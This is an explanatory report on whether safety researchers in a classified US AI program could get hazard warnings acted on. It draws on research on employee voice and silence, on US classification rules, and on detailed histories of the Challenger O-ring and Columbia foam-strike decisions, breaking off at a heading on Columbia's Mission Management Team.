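# Whether safety staff can be heard in hierarchical and classified organizations

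## Speaking up, secrecy and drifting safety standards: the basic ideas

Organizations that run dangerous technology, such as spacecraft, warships and nuclear weapons plants, depend on their own staff to notice hazards and report them. The person who notices a hazard is often junior to the person who can stop the work. Rank, deadline pressure and official secrecy can each keep the warning from reaching someone with that authority. All three would probably be present if the United States developed advanced artificial intelligence as a classified government program. Safety researchers in such a program would have the job of finding out whether an AI system might cause harm its developers did not intend. Could they raise concerns and get the program to act on them?

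No classified program to build frontier AI has a public record, so nobody can say from experience whether safety staff in one would be heard. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, considers a single government project and expects the technical teams who handle the models to learn of new risks first. A June 2026 White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directs agencies to set up a classified process for benchmarking the cyber capabilities of advanced models, but this is far short of classifying the development work itself. The best available evidence on what would happen to a warning inside a fully classified program comes from other hierarchical organizations that did dangerous work, some of them in secret.

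A warning has to get through four steps before it does any good:

1. Someone notices the hazard.
2. That person says so.
3. The message reaches a person with authority over the work.
4. That person changes the decision.

A failure at any of the four steps can look the same from outside, because the accident happens either way, but the remedies have little in common. Encouraging staff to be bolder does nothing for an engineer who has already complained three times, and a direct line to the director doesn't help a team that no longer sees anything wrong. A hazard also leads to a changed decision only if every step works. As an invented example, if each step worked four times in five, independently of the others, only about 41 percent of hazards would end in a changed decision, and making one step perfect would raise that only to 51 percent. Real steps aren't independent, since a manager who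 brushes off one warning may never hear the next. Noort, Reader and Gillespie (2021), in *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents*, cite earlier findings that junior team members speak up less, or later, when their leaders listen badly.

### Voice, silence and exit

Voice means telling someone with power to act about a problem, when saying nothing would be easier. The term goes back to the economist Albert Hirschman, whose 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* examined what people do when a firm or organization lets them down. They can exit, by resigning or taking their business elsewhere, or stay and use voice to try to change what they object to. The book's comparison favored exit, because leaving generally requires no sacrifice unless loyalty holds a person back, while complaining takes time, effort and perhaps money. Hirschman softened this view in a later essay, citing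 the protests that followed the American invasion of Cambodia and the Kent State shootings in 1970 as a reminder that people sometimes find speaking out rewarding in itself.

Exit (leaving) can weaken voice (speaking up). If discontented people can leave easily, less pressure for change builds up inside the organization, and those who leave take their knowledge of the problem with them. But people can also do both, for example by complaining for a year and then resigning in public.

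Employees can also stay silent. Elizabeth Morrison's review *Employee Voice and Silence* (2014) defines silence as withholding concerns, or information about problems, from people higher in the organization. Nechanska, Hughes and Dundon (2018), in *Towards an integration of employee voice and silence*, point out that silence can lead to exit or be a form of loyalty in Hirschman's scheme. Employees who have no voice may leave, or they may stay, say nothing and hope that things improve. A manager of a quiet team can't easily tell which of these is happening, or whether the team has nothing to report.

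Research reviewed in *Perceived organizational silence climate and turnover intention* found that employees kept quiet because they worried about negative labels, damaged relationships and lost influence. The research also links silence to common management habits, such as never responding to earlier suggestions or treating dissent as disloyalty when deciding promotions. The opposite condition is usually called psychological safety, a belief shared within a team that its members can take interpersonal risks, such as admitting a mistake or contradicting the boss, without suffering for it. *Breaking the silence* notes that this belief depends partly on how the organization has treated people who spoke up before.

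All of this concerns the second step. The fourth step has a separate, less settled literature. Pandolfo, Reader and Gillespie (2025), in *Safety listening in organizations*, reviewed work on how people respond to warnings and found 36 terms or definitions for such responses, typically framed around the listener's motives. They trace this focus on motives to the surveys and interviews researchers had used, which capture how people perceive listening. They propose defining listening by what the listener does after someone speaks.

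The best evidence that speaking up is not enough comes from aviation. Noort, Reader and Gillespie coded 14,128 conversational turns in cockpit voice recorder transcripts from 172 accidents. The crew had spoken up about a hazard in all but two of the accidents, so silence cannot explain most of them. Earlier research, which relied heavily on imagined and simulated hazards, had suggested that people raise only about 44 percent of their concerns. The two figures don't measure the same thing, since one counts accidents in which anybody spoke and the other counts individual concerns. Noort and colleagues had also expected mortal danger to make people speak up. A researcher at a desk who is uneasy about something a model might do next year faces no such danger, so the lower figure may be a better guide to whether that researcher would speak up. *An integrative systematic review of employee silence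 and voice in healthcare* reports that hospital inquiries found both professionals who stayed silent on critical matters and staff who voiced concerns that nobody acted on until disaster struck.

### Drift and structural secrecy

The first step, noticing, is often hard. Two ideas from the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who spent years studying the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger, help explain why.

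In normalization of deviance, people gradually come to accept a departure from a safety standard because no disaster has followed. Vaughan (2006), in *NASA Revisited*, describes how NASA accepted one anomaly, then more, until flying with damaged parts was routine. Each decision made sense to the people making it, so by the end they saw little reason to warn anyone.

Structural secrecy is Vaughan's term for the way division of labor, hierarchy and paperwork hide information from decision-makers, even when nobody intends it. Vaughan's *System Effects* contrasts it with individual secrecy, where people deliberately keep bad news from the top. Everyone at NASA knew that damage kept recurring, but top administrators and safety regulators missed how serious it was because they depended on the project groups' own analysis.

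### How US classification works

Classification deliberately hides information, and there are penalties for disclosing it. The Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526* explains that presidents have set most of the rules by executive order, although Congress has legislated on parts of the system. Barack Obama signed the governing order in December 2009. The order, reproduced in the Information Security Oversight Office's *Classified National Security Information* (2009), sets three levels according to the harm that officials could reasonably expect if the information got out: Confidential for damage to national security, Secret for serious damage, and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. Secrets about nuclear weapons are governed separately by the Atomic Energy Act of 1954.

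Officials may classify only information that falls into certain categories, but the categories are broad. They include scientific and technological matters relating to national security, and the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems. A dangerous flaw in a government AI model could plausibly fall under either.

A security clearance is an official decision that a person is eligible to see classified information, but it does not by itself give access to any particular file. The order also requires a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know, which is a determination that the person requires that specific information for an authorized government task. Two engineers with the same Top Secret clearance, working at neighboring desks, may therefore be barred from discussing each other's work.

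Officials can further restrict an especially sensitive subject to a named list of people by putting it in a compartment, which the order calls a "special access program." Unless the president authorizes someone else, only a few cabinet-level officials and their principal deputies may create one. They need either a statute that requires it or a finding that the threat to the information is exceptional and the ordinary rules are not enough. They must keep the number of people with access reasonably small and review the program every year. The restriction can apply to overseers too. The Information Security Oversight Office, part of the National Archives, oversees the whole classification system, but for extraordinarily sensitive programs an agency head may admit only its director.

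Government employees and contractors who disclose classified information to an unauthorized person, even through negligence, are liable to sanctions ranging from a reprimand to dismissal and loss of access. A person in a classified job cannot work without access. Resigning does not lift the restriction, because departing employees may not take classified information with them. This changes Hirschman's choice considerably. When a researcher quits a classified program over a hazard, the program loses a critic, but the researcher may be unable to tell the public what the hazard is.

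The order also contains some protections. Officials may not classify information to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error, or to spare an agency embarrassment. Staff who believe that something is wrongly classified can challenge it and appeal to an interagency panel, and the order bars retribution against them for doing so. When there is an imminent threat to life, the agency head or a designee may disclose classified information to people who would not normally be eligible for it.

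These provisions probably help less with a safety warning than they seem to. A successful challenge changes the marking on a document but not the machine it describes. The emergency power belongs to the agency's leaders, who may be the people the researcher has failed to convince. A serious defect in a secret system can be both embarrassing and genuinely secret, in which case the ban on hiding embarrassments would not force anyone to reveal it.

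Legal secrecy and structural secrecy can leave the people at the top equally ignorant. One way to tell them apart is to ask what would have happened if a worried engineer had telephoned the head of the organization. At NASA, the obstacles to explaining the shuttle's recurring damage were mostly rank, habit and a review process that relied on the project's own conclusions. In a compartmented program, the same call could be a punishable disclosure if the head was not on the access list. Compartments can also worsen structural secrecy, because fewer specialists are able to check an analysis for mistakes. An organization can reduce structural secrecy itself, for instance by paying for independent tests or changing who reports to whom, but legal secrecy remains until someone with the authority to do so grants the listener access.

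### Where the evidence comes from

The useful cases resemble a classified AI program in at least one respect and have left enough documents for outsiders to follow a warning through the organization. The two space shuttle losses and the Navy's two collisions in 2017 involved hierarchy and schedule pressure, but little or no legal secrecy. Secrecy is central in the cases of the Manhattan Project, the nuclear weapons plants at Rocky Flats and Hanford, and the intelligence agencies. The Navy's reactor program is also secret and strictly hierarchical but has a reputation for safety, so it is a test of whether those conditions necessarily prevent warnings from being heard.

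This sample of warnings is skewed toward those that preceded disasters. Vaughan observes in *NASA Revisited* that after every disaster, officials set up an investigation, a public spectacle follows, and a report assigns blame. Nobody convenes a commission when a manager hears a concern, postpones a launch and replaces the part. NASA did respond this way to other hazards. Vaughan mentions that the agency halted flights for clear threats, including a cracked fuel duct to the shuttle's main engine. Few people outside the field have heard of that case, and warnings that turned out to be mistaken leave even less of a record.

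Studying only accidents can make an organization seem much less responsive to warnings than it is. Suppose that staff raise 1,000 warnings, 50 of them are correct, and managers act on 45 of those 50. They ignore the other five, and an accident follows in each case. Investigators who study the accidents will find an ignored warning behind each one, and may well conclude that managers never listen, even though they acted on nine out of ten correct warnings. The investigators are also unlikely to see the 950 false alarms that made the five so hard to pick out.

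The cockpit research has this limit too. Noort and colleagues left out normal flights and close calls, so their transcripts can't show how many crashes speaking up prevented. *Safety listening in high-risk situations*, by Pandolfo, Reader and Gillespie, partly fills this gap with 45 flight-deck transcripts that include near misses as well as crashes. Nothing comparable exists for secret programs. The public learns about warnings in those programs only through declassification, a lawsuit, an official inquiry or a leak, and successful warnings may stay hidden as long as failed ones.

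Hindsight affects the evidence that survives. Vaughan said in an interview (Davies 1996, *Risk in the rules*) that she put off talking to NASA staff about Challenger because such a public event was going to distort their recollections. She worked first from documents that engineers and managers had written at the time. Where such documents exist, they deserve more weight than later testimony, especially on what people believed before the accident.

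So we can't use the cases to estimate the probability that a given warning will succeed. They are much better evidence of how warnings fail, including at which of the four steps, in front of whom and under what rule. One well-documented case can establish that a mechanism exists, and one success under secrecy shows that secrecy doesn't always defeat a warning. Applying either finding to AI requires a further inference, which is fairly strong where the mechanism depends on things a classified AI program would certainly have, such as clearances, need to know and a chain of command, and weaker where it depends on the particulars of rockets or ships.

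## Challenger, 1986: how O-ring damage came to be accepted

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard. The official inquiry, usually called the Rogers Commission (Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, 1986), traced the loss to a joint near the bottom of the right-hand booster rocket, where the seals had failed and let burning gas escape. Engineers had been objecting to the joint's design for more than eight years, and several of them argued against the launch the night before.

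### The joint and the standard it had to meet

NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama managed the boosters, and a contractor, Morton Thiokol, built them in Utah. Each booster was a stack of steel segments. Workers at the Kennedy Space Center in Florida fitted the rim of one segment into a slot in the next to form what engineers called field joints. Two rubber O-rings, each just over a quarter of an inch thick, ran around each joint to stop gas from leaking, with putty in front to shield them from the heat. At ignition, the rising pressure was supposed to push the primary ring into the gap and seal it within a fraction of a second. If the primary ring failed, the secondary ring was supposed to seal the gap the same way.

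Under the shuttle's 1977 requirements, most systems had to be fail-safe, meaning that the crew could still end the mission successfully after one failure. Two working O-rings would have met that standard. But a pressure test the same year showed that the joint opened under load, although Thiokol's designers had expected it to close, and that the secondary ring could lose contact with the metal. In October 1977, Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable. He then drafted two more memos, in 1978 and 1979, which his branch chief signed and sent to their superiors. The Rogers Commission found no reply to either.

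Marshall's managers conceded the point in 1982, after further tests. That December they changed the joint's classification from Criticality 1R, where the R stood for redundant, to Criticality 1, which meant that the failure of one seal could destroy the vehicle and kill the crew. The joint no longer met the fail-safe rule, so the shuttle needed a waiver to fly. NASA headquarters approved one on March 28, 1983, a week before the next launch. Michael Weeks, who signed it, told the commission that people in the program had thought of the booster as "one of the least worrisome things we had." Several managers still believed that the secondary ring would work unless the parts fit together badly.

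Nobody had expected hot gas to touch the O-rings. On the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, it burned 0.053 inch into a primary ring, a kind of damage engineers called erosion. The managers who reviewed the third flight never discussed it. Engineers worried more about blow-by, in which gas gets past a ring that has not yet sealed, because a ring erodes much faster while gas is flowing around it.

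### How each review built on the last

Vaughan found the same sequence repeating itself in the history of the joint:

1. Engineers find a sign of danger, such as unexpected damage.
2. Officials formally acknowledge that the risk has grown.
3. Engineers review the evidence.
4. Officials formally accept the risk.
5. The shuttle flies.

If a shuttle came back safely with O-ring damage, the flight became evidence at the next review that the damage was acceptable. Most of this reasoning took place in NASA's flight readiness reviews, a series of meetings that began with the contractor, went up through Marshall's project managers and ended at headquarters.

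Flight 41-B, in February 1984, went through all five steps. Inspectors found erosion in a field joint and a nozzle joint. Thiokol filed a problem report, and Marshall began tracking the damage as a technical issue. Thiokol calculated that a jet of gas could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inch, and cited a laboratory test in which a ring with 0.095 inch missing still sealed at three times the motor's pressure. In late March, headquarters agreed to fly with the possibility of some erosion. The Rogers Commission's appendix on the reviews dates the first talk of "acceptable" erosion to that month. NASA now permitted a certain amount of damage, with a safety margin of about 5 percent, although the original design had allowed for none. Headquarters also asked for a formal study of the joints but did not hold up the next launch, on April 6, for it. It received the final answer to that request in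 August 1985.

Flight 51-C launched on January 24, 1985, after a record cold spell, with its O-rings at 53°F. Soot got past the primary rings in two field joints, and heat reached a secondary ring for the first time. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, sent an urgent message demanding a full history of the erosion. Thiokol's engineers identified cold as a factor and warned that the next flight could behave the same way, but the company still judged the condition acceptable. Mulloy took an 18-page briefing to the next level of review. The version that reached headquarters on February 21 was one page long and did not mention temperature. It cited the review held after 41-B and justified the risk by the short exposure to gas and by redundancy, which NASA had officially stopped counting on two years earlier.

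The worst damage came on flight 51-B, in April 1985. Inspectors who took the boosters apart in June found that a primary ring in a nozzle joint had never sealed. Gas had eaten away 0.171 inch of it, almost twice the predicted maximum, and had begun to erode the secondary ring. Mulloy imposed a launch constraint, which under Marshall's rules barred further flights until engineers solved the problem or found sufficient reason to think it would not recur. The review blamed the preflight leak test. At the pressure technicians had used, the putty could hide a ring that was not sealing, so they would use a higher pressure in future. On July 2 Mulloy presented the problem to headquarters as closed, and the next shuttle launched on July 29. He waived the constraint for that flight and the five that followed. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, later suggested to him that if the erosion prediction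 had failed for the nozzle joint, he should have doubted the matching prediction for the field joint.

Thiokol and NASA both knew that the stronger leak test helped cause erosion. The test air blew holes through the putty, and at ignition the holes focused hot gas into jets. Marshall had raised the test pressure for field joints in early 1984. According to the Rogers Commission's table of flights, inspectors found damaged or overheated field-joint rings, or blow-by, after one of the nine flights before that change and six of the fifteen after it.

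By late 1985, managers were describing new damage as "within experience base." In December they told headquarters that the previous flight had no anomalies, although nine days earlier a lower board had heard about that flight's O-ring erosion and blow-by.

Vaughan argues that the warnings looked much weaker at the time than they do now. Some warnings were mixed because two flights with undamaged rings followed the trouble of early and mid-1984. The warning about cold seemed weak because few people expected Florida to have another such freeze soon. Once damage turned up on most flights, people came to see it as routine. Vaughan found a similar pattern in how the warnings looked before foam strikes led to the loss of Columbia in 2003.

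Structural secrecy made this worse. Marshall never told the program's top managers about the launch constraint, and its tracking system listed the problem as closed five days before Challenger flew. A Thiokol engineer had requested the closure while his team was still working on a repair, and he told Rogers he did so "because I was asked to do it."

But the people closest to the joint were becoming more alarmed. Roger Boisjoly, a seal specialist at Thiokol, warned his vice president in a July 1985 memo that a field joint could fail in the same way and kill a crew. The company set up a task force the next month. In an October memo that began with the word "HELP!", Robert Ebeling, who managed the assembly of the motors, reported that other departments were delaying the task force. Ebeling came to think that Thiokol should stop shipping motors until it had fixed the seals. He said so to other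 members of the task force but, as he admitted to the commission, "not to the right people."

### The night before the launch

On January 27, forecasters expected about 26°F at launch time the next morning. Ebeling gathered his colleagues in Utah and telephoned Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at Kennedy. McDonald asked the engineers for a recommendation and said that they, not the program managers, should make the decision. In a first conference call, at 5:45 p.m. Eastern time, Thiokol suggested a delay. Judson Lovingood, the deputy manager of Marshall's shuttle office, advised his superior, Stanley Reinartz, to alert Arnold Aldrich, who managed the whole shuttle program, but Reinartz told the Rogers Commission that he decided not to.

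The main call began at 8:45 p.m. and connected Utah, Alabama and Florida, with charts sent by fax. Boisjoly argued that cold would stiffen the rubber and slow it down, so sealing the gap would be like shoving a brick instead of a sponge into a crack. If the primary ring took too long to seal, the joint might open too far for the secondary ring to seal it. He had seen the black grease behind the rings from 51-C, the coldest flight so far. Thiokol also had bench tests in which a ring at 100°F stayed in contact with metal plates as they moved apart. At 75°F the ring lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes.

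Someone on the line objected that gas had also got past the O-rings on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly answered that the cold flight had been much worse. When asked to quantify his concern, he said he could not.

Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, then presented the company's recommendation not to launch unless the O-rings were at 53°F or warmer. Mulloy asked Joseph Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programs, for his view, and Kilminster backed the engineers. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but added that he would not launch over the contractor's objection. Mulloy argued that none of the data changed the case for flying. He also complained that Thiokol was trying to create a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights, and that the rule might delay the shuttle until April.

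Kilminster asked for five minutes off the line, which became about thirty. Arnold Thompson, another Thiokol engineer, went to the managers' end of the table and sketched the joint for them. Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot. Both men stopped when they saw that they weren't persuading the managers. Jerald Mason, the most senior executive in the room, said they had to make a management decision and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The four managers present then agreed to launch. They reasoned that a ring could lose three times as much material as on the worst previous flight and still seal, and that the secondary ring would be in position if the primary failed to seal.

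At about 11 p.m. Kilminster read out the new recommendation. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Boisjoly later testified that he had said all he could and that managers had the right to decide after hearing an engineer. Hardy and the others at Marshall had not heard the argument in Utah, so the silence sounded like agreement to them.

McDonald kept objecting at Kennedy, telling the NASA managers there that if anything went wrong, he would not want to explain the decision to a board of inquiry. Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich around 11:30 p.m. about the ships that would recover the boosters but did not mention the O-rings. The launch director, the head of space flight at headquarters and Aldrich all testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. The commission estimated that the joint temperature at Challenger's launch was 31°F, 22 degrees colder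 than on any earlier flight.

### Who had to prove what

At an ordinary readiness review, the contractor had to show that its hardware was fit to fly. That night, Lund testified, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." He said he noticed the reversal only several days later, but Boisjoly had felt it during the call. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that proof had been impossible, because five of Challenger's six field joints did not fail. Even an engineer who understood the rubber perfectly might only have been able to say that one joint would probably leak.

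Nobody announced this change in the rules, but the earlier reviews largely explain it. They had made it normal to fly with damaged O-rings, so anyone proposing to stop now had to justify it. Thiokol had also weakened its position by recommending more flights after the cold launch of 1985. Mulloy was right to question the exact limit of 53°F, which was only the lowest temperature NASA had flown at, and no test had shown that the seals failed just below it. But this didn't show that 31°F was safe. Boisjoly had been trying since October to get more data on how the rubber behaved, but the task force struggled for support, and the resulting lack of data counted against him.

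Waiting for warmer weather would have done NASA far less harm than losing a shuttle and its crew, so even a modest chance of failure was a good reason to wait. Anyone who demanded proof of failure was ignoring that difference.

### Two explanations of the same decision

The Rogers Commission concluded that the decision process was flawed, and that officials would probably not have launched if they had known all the facts. It criticized Marshall for trying to resolve serious problems internally instead of reporting them to higher management. It also found that Thiokol's management had reversed itself, at Marshall's urging, to accommodate a major customer. *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of the Marshall center, summarizes the charge that managers knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous but failed to tell senior officials or act quickly.

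The Rogers Commission also blamed the schedule. NASA was aiming for 24 flights a year by 1990, although nine flights in 1985 had strained its staff and its supply of spare parts. Managers held Challenger's final headquarters review while the previous shuttle was still in orbit, so they could not consider the damage to that flight's O-rings. The commission found no evidence for rumors that someone outside NASA had pushed for the launch, perhaps to coincide with the president's State of the Union address.

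The House Committee on Science and Technology reviewed the commission's work later in 1986 and disagreed about the main cause. It put less weight on poor communication than on years of bad technical decisions by people who had the information. It also held that Congress had helped create the pressure to fly more often.

Vaughan began with a suspicion close to the commission's. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, she was looking for an example of organizational misconduct, and NASA seemed to fit. But in the National Archives she found that managers had consistently followed the agency's procedures and that the commission had misunderstood their technical language. In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan recalls that finding mistakes in the documentary record turned her study into a revisionist account. An outsider could misread "waiver", for example,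 as a sign that somebody broke a rule, but at NASA a waiver was a formal procedure, with paperwork and signatures.

Her full theory has three parts. The first, normalization of deviance, happened within the group of engineers and managers who worked on the boosters. The second, structural secrecy, kept outsiders from correcting them. The third, the culture of production, is her name for the assumptions about cost, schedule, rules and evidence that everyone in the program took for granted. Under those assumptions, flying with known flaws was ordinary and an argument without numbers was weak. Schedule pressure is therefore part of her account, but nobody had to consciously trade lives for a launch date. She told Davies that outside conditions "trickle down" through an organization in subtle ways. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) likewise presents her thesis as being about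 politicians' decisions as well as those of NASA's engineers and managers.

Vaughan's account fits the years before the launch well. Managers wrote down what they were accepting, and engineers took part in accepting it. Boisjoly testified that he had been comfortable flying in normal temperatures because tests showed that the secondary ring kept contact during the first 170 milliseconds. The commission's emphasis on communication also does not easily explain what happened in August 1985, when Thiokol and Marshall gave headquarters a detailed history of the erosion and advised that it was safe to keep flying. Headquarters continued the flights. William Lucas, the director of Marshall, learned before the launch that some people at Thiokol had first recommended against flying below 53°F, and he did not intervene either. Several officials later said they would have stopped the launch if they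 had known more, but they said this knowing that seven people had died.

Her account arguably lets the managers off too lightly. They did not follow all of NASA's rules. One rule required Marshall to report launch constraints to the program manager, and Marshall never reported this one. Mulloy defended his silence on the night before the launch by saying that the O-rings were an issue for his own level and that no launch rule had been broken. Aldrich, however, testified that the program required critical problems to be reported to him and to headquarters. Lovingood had also advised Reinartz to alert Aldrich. Drift can explain why these men thought the risk was small, but it does less to excuse their silence about a two-hour argument over whether the rocket would work.

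### The flights missing from the temperature data

People also disagree about whether the engineers could have won with better charts. During the call, people compared only the flights that had suffered O-ring damage, whose temperatures ranged from 53°F to 75°F with no obvious pattern. A pattern appeared when the Rogers Commission added the flights without damage. All four flights at 63°F or below had trouble in a field joint, compared with three of the twenty at 66°F or above.

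One of the twenty warmer flights lost its boosters at sea, which leaves 23 with known results. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four of the coldest flights would be among the seven with trouble is about 1 in 250. Differences in leak-test pressure don't explain this, because among the fifteen flights after the pressure was raised, all four cold flights had trouble, compared with two of the eleven warm ones.

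Edward Tufte, a specialist in the display of data, argued in his 1997 book *Visual Explanations* that a proper chart would have made the danger plain. Boisjoly and three co-authors replied in 2002 that Tufte had misunderstood the engineers' argument and had mixed O-ring temperatures with air temperatures. The strength of the temperature evidence also depends on which joints are counted. If the nozzle joints are included, ten of the nineteen warm flights also had trouble, and the chance that all four cold flights would have trouble by luck rises to about 1 in 9. An engineer would have needed to separate the two kinds of joint and look up the flights with no damage, all within a few hours.

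Tufte's criticism is still partly right, because the engineers left out their most useful comparison. But NASA and Thiokol had had a year since the cold flight to make that comparison, and neither did. A better chart might have changed Lund's or Hardy's mind, but it would not have shown exactly what would happen at 31°F, which the engineers were being asked to prove.

### What happened to the engineers

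The Online Ethics Center recounts that the commission learned about the teleconference from McDonald. He, Boisjoly and other Thiokol engineers then testified in detail about how their managers had overruled them. Thiokol took McDonald and Boisjoly off their previous duties that spring. Rogers publicly criticized the company for this, and members of Congress threatened its contracts. Thiokol then put McDonald in charge of redesigning the joint and told Congress it was proud of its employees' contributions to the inquiry.

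Boisjoly fared worse. Colleagues and neighbors, many of whom depended on Thiokol for a living, shunned him. He went on sick leave, was diagnosed with post-traumatic stress and never returned to his job. In 1988 the American Association for the Advancement of Science gave him its award for scientific freedom and responsibility, and he spent much of his later life lecturing to engineers about ethics. Ebeling retired soon after the accident. Thirty years later he still told reporters that he blamed himself for not stopping the launch.

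## Columbia, 2003: the foam strike and the refused requests for images

The space shuttle Columbia broke apart during re-entry on February 1, 2003, killing all seven people aboard. About 80 seconds after its launch on January 16, a large piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank and hit the left wing. NASA engineers saw the strike on film the next day, and staff made three separate attempts to get military pictures of the wing in orbit, but none succeeded. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003) reconstructs these attempts largely from emails, logs and meeting transcripts that date from the flight.

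### How falling foam became a maintenance matter

The tank held liquid oxygen at −297°F and liquid hydrogen at −423°F, and the foam stopped ice from forming on the outside. NASA's design rules prohibited the tank from shedding debris that could endanger the shuttle. The shuttle's heat shield was so fragile that a thumbnail could mark parts of it. Tiles covered the underside, and reinforced carbon-carbon panels protected the front edges of the wings.

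The first shuttle flight, in 1981, broke the debris rule, and NASA had to replace more than 300 tiles. Engineers said they would have had trouble clearing Columbia to fly if they had expected so much debris. But shuttles kept landing safely, with an average of 143 marks on their tiles, and repairing the marks between flights became routine. The Board called this "normalization of deviance," a term it borrowed from Vaughan.

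Some of the largest pieces came from the bipod ramp, a wedge of foam shaped by hand where the shuttle joined the tank. The Board confirmed seven losses from the left ramp, including Columbia's, in the 72 flights with good enough pictures, or about one flight in ten. NASA had missed two of them. After the first, in 1983, it closed the case because technicians had repaired the shuttle, although nobody had corrected the cause. After another in 1992, one NASA office called the damage an "accepted risk", meaning a real threat that the program had decided to tolerate, while another office decided that the same event was not a safety issue. Over time managers stopped distinguishing clearly between the two classifications.

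In October 2002, two flights before Columbia's, a 4-by-5-by-12-inch chunk of the ramp gouged the insulation on a booster. NASA's photo analysts recommended listing the loss as an "in-flight anomaly", which would have obliged NASA to solve the problem, or prove it harmless, before the next launch. NASA had given that label to every earlier ramp loss it knew about. This time managers only told the tank's project office to look for the cause, and they let the deadline for finding it slip until after Columbia's planned return. The Board suspected that the schedule influenced them. NASA was determined to launch Node 2, a section of the International Space Station, on February 19, 2004, and a delay would have put that date at risk.

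At the review for the next flight, the tank project argued that lost foam had never caused dangerous damage in 112 flights, including three with known ramp losses. This was weak evidence, because even if each ramp loss had a one-in-ten chance of destroying a shuttle, three in a row would be harmless about 73 percent of the time. The project also wrongly claimed in its slides that the ramp's design had not changed. NASA's headquarters safety office put the chance of the foam staying on at 99 percent, but its calculation left out three earlier losses and included the right-hand ramp, where nobody had ever seen a loss. Bryan O'Connor, the agency's head of safety, questioned the reasoning, and the reviewers agreed to call the foam an accepted risk before approving the flight. The documents for Columbia's review don't discuss the October loss, because the rules required a discussion only if it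 was an anomaly.

### The three requests

On January 17, the photo analysts found that no camera had a clear view of the impact. One was out of focus because of a badly maintained lens. The analysts had never seen such a large piece of foam hit a shuttle so late in its ascent. Their chair, Bob Page, made the first request for images when he asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager at Kennedy Space Center, to get pictures of the wing in orbit.

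That same afternoon, before any analysis had started, senior managers at NASA and its main contractor, United Space Alliance, decided that the problem could wait until after the holiday weekend. Boeing's engineers worked on it anyway. They estimated that the foam had hit at about 510 miles per hour, and used a program called Crater to predict how far it would penetrate the tiles. Engineers had tested Crater on pieces of up to 3 cubic inches, and the piece that hit Columbia was about 400 times larger. Crater predicted damage deeper than the tiles. The engineers discounted the result because Crater usually overestimated damage and did not account for the tiles' stronger inner layer.

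A similar model, built for ice, indicated that debris could pierce a wing panel if it struck at more than 15 degrees. In one of the engineers' scenarios, the foam hit at 21 degrees. They discounted this result too because foam is less dense than ice, although some of them were uncomfortable with the argument. The location of the strike mattered a great deal, but they could not determine it from the launch film.

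By then engineers from NASA, Boeing and United Space Alliance had formed a Debris Assessment Team. NASA's procedures called for a "tiger team", with defined responsibilities and a manager in charge, but nobody gave the group that status. On January 21, a United Space Alliance manager whose staff were on the team asked Lambert Austin, NASA's head of shuttle systems integration, how to get images. Austin made the second request by calling a military liaison office, stressing that he was only gathering information.

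The team made the third request later that day, when its NASA co-chair, Rodney Rocha, emailed his superiors in the engineering directorate to ask whether they could "petition (beg) for outside agency assistance." Requests normally went through the mission's managers, but they had taken little part in the team's work. Because Rocha went through engineering, managers treated the pictures as something engineers wanted rather than something the mission needed.

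On the morning of January 22, Hale also called a military representative, and US Strategic Command began working out how to photograph Columbia. Neither Hale nor Austin had asked permission from Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team, the group of senior managers responsible for the flight. When Austin told her about the calls, she tried to find out who had a "requirement" for images. The managers she asked said they had none, but she never asked the Debris Assessment Team. NASA canceled the request at 8:30 a.m., within 90 minutes of making it. According to notes that the Board obtained, Ham said the program had dropped the idea because "even if we saw something, we couldn't do anything about it."

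This ended the first two requests. Rocha's manager answered the third only indirectly, by forwarding word that the office in charge of the orbiter was not asking for outside help. The team took this as a refusal, but Ham had been responding to Hale's and Austin's calls and later said she didn't know the team wanted images. A contractor manager told the team's other co-chair that NASA would seek pictures only for a "mandatory need." When the Board later asked team members what "mandatory need" meant, most of them shrugged.

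Rocha then wrote an email calling the decision wrong and "bordering on irresponsible". He warned of grave hazards and cited the NASA posters that told staff to speak up if something was unsafe. He printed the email and showed it to a colleague, but never sent it. He told investigators that he had not wanted to jump the chain of command. He had already made the request in writing, and the next day he argued in person with an expert whom managers trusted, but he did not take the only remaining step of going over his superiors' heads.

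Besides the three requests, the Board counted at least eight missed opportunities to discover the damage:

| Date | Opportunity | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| January 19 | Rocha asks whether the crew will inspect the wing | He gets no reply |
| January 21 | Austin mentions that the crew filmed the tank after it separated | Nobody asks the crew for the rest of the film |
| January 21 | A speaker mentions the strike at a meeting between NASA headquarters and the National Imagery and Mapping Agency | Participants discuss asking for images but do nothing |
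| January 22 | Hale asks the military to start planning | NASA cancels the request |
| January 22 | Mike Card, a safety manager at headquarters, calls a safety official in Houston | The official says he has heard that the strike is within past experience |
| January 22 | Card calls O'Connor | O'Connor defers to the shuttle managers |
| January 23 | Barbara Conte of Mission Control offers to pursue images for Rocha | Rocha declines, expecting managers to refuse |
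| January 29 | Card and William Readdy, NASA's head of space flight, discuss a military offer of images | Readdy accepts only at low priority, and nobody takes any |

### How the Mission Management Team heard the evidence

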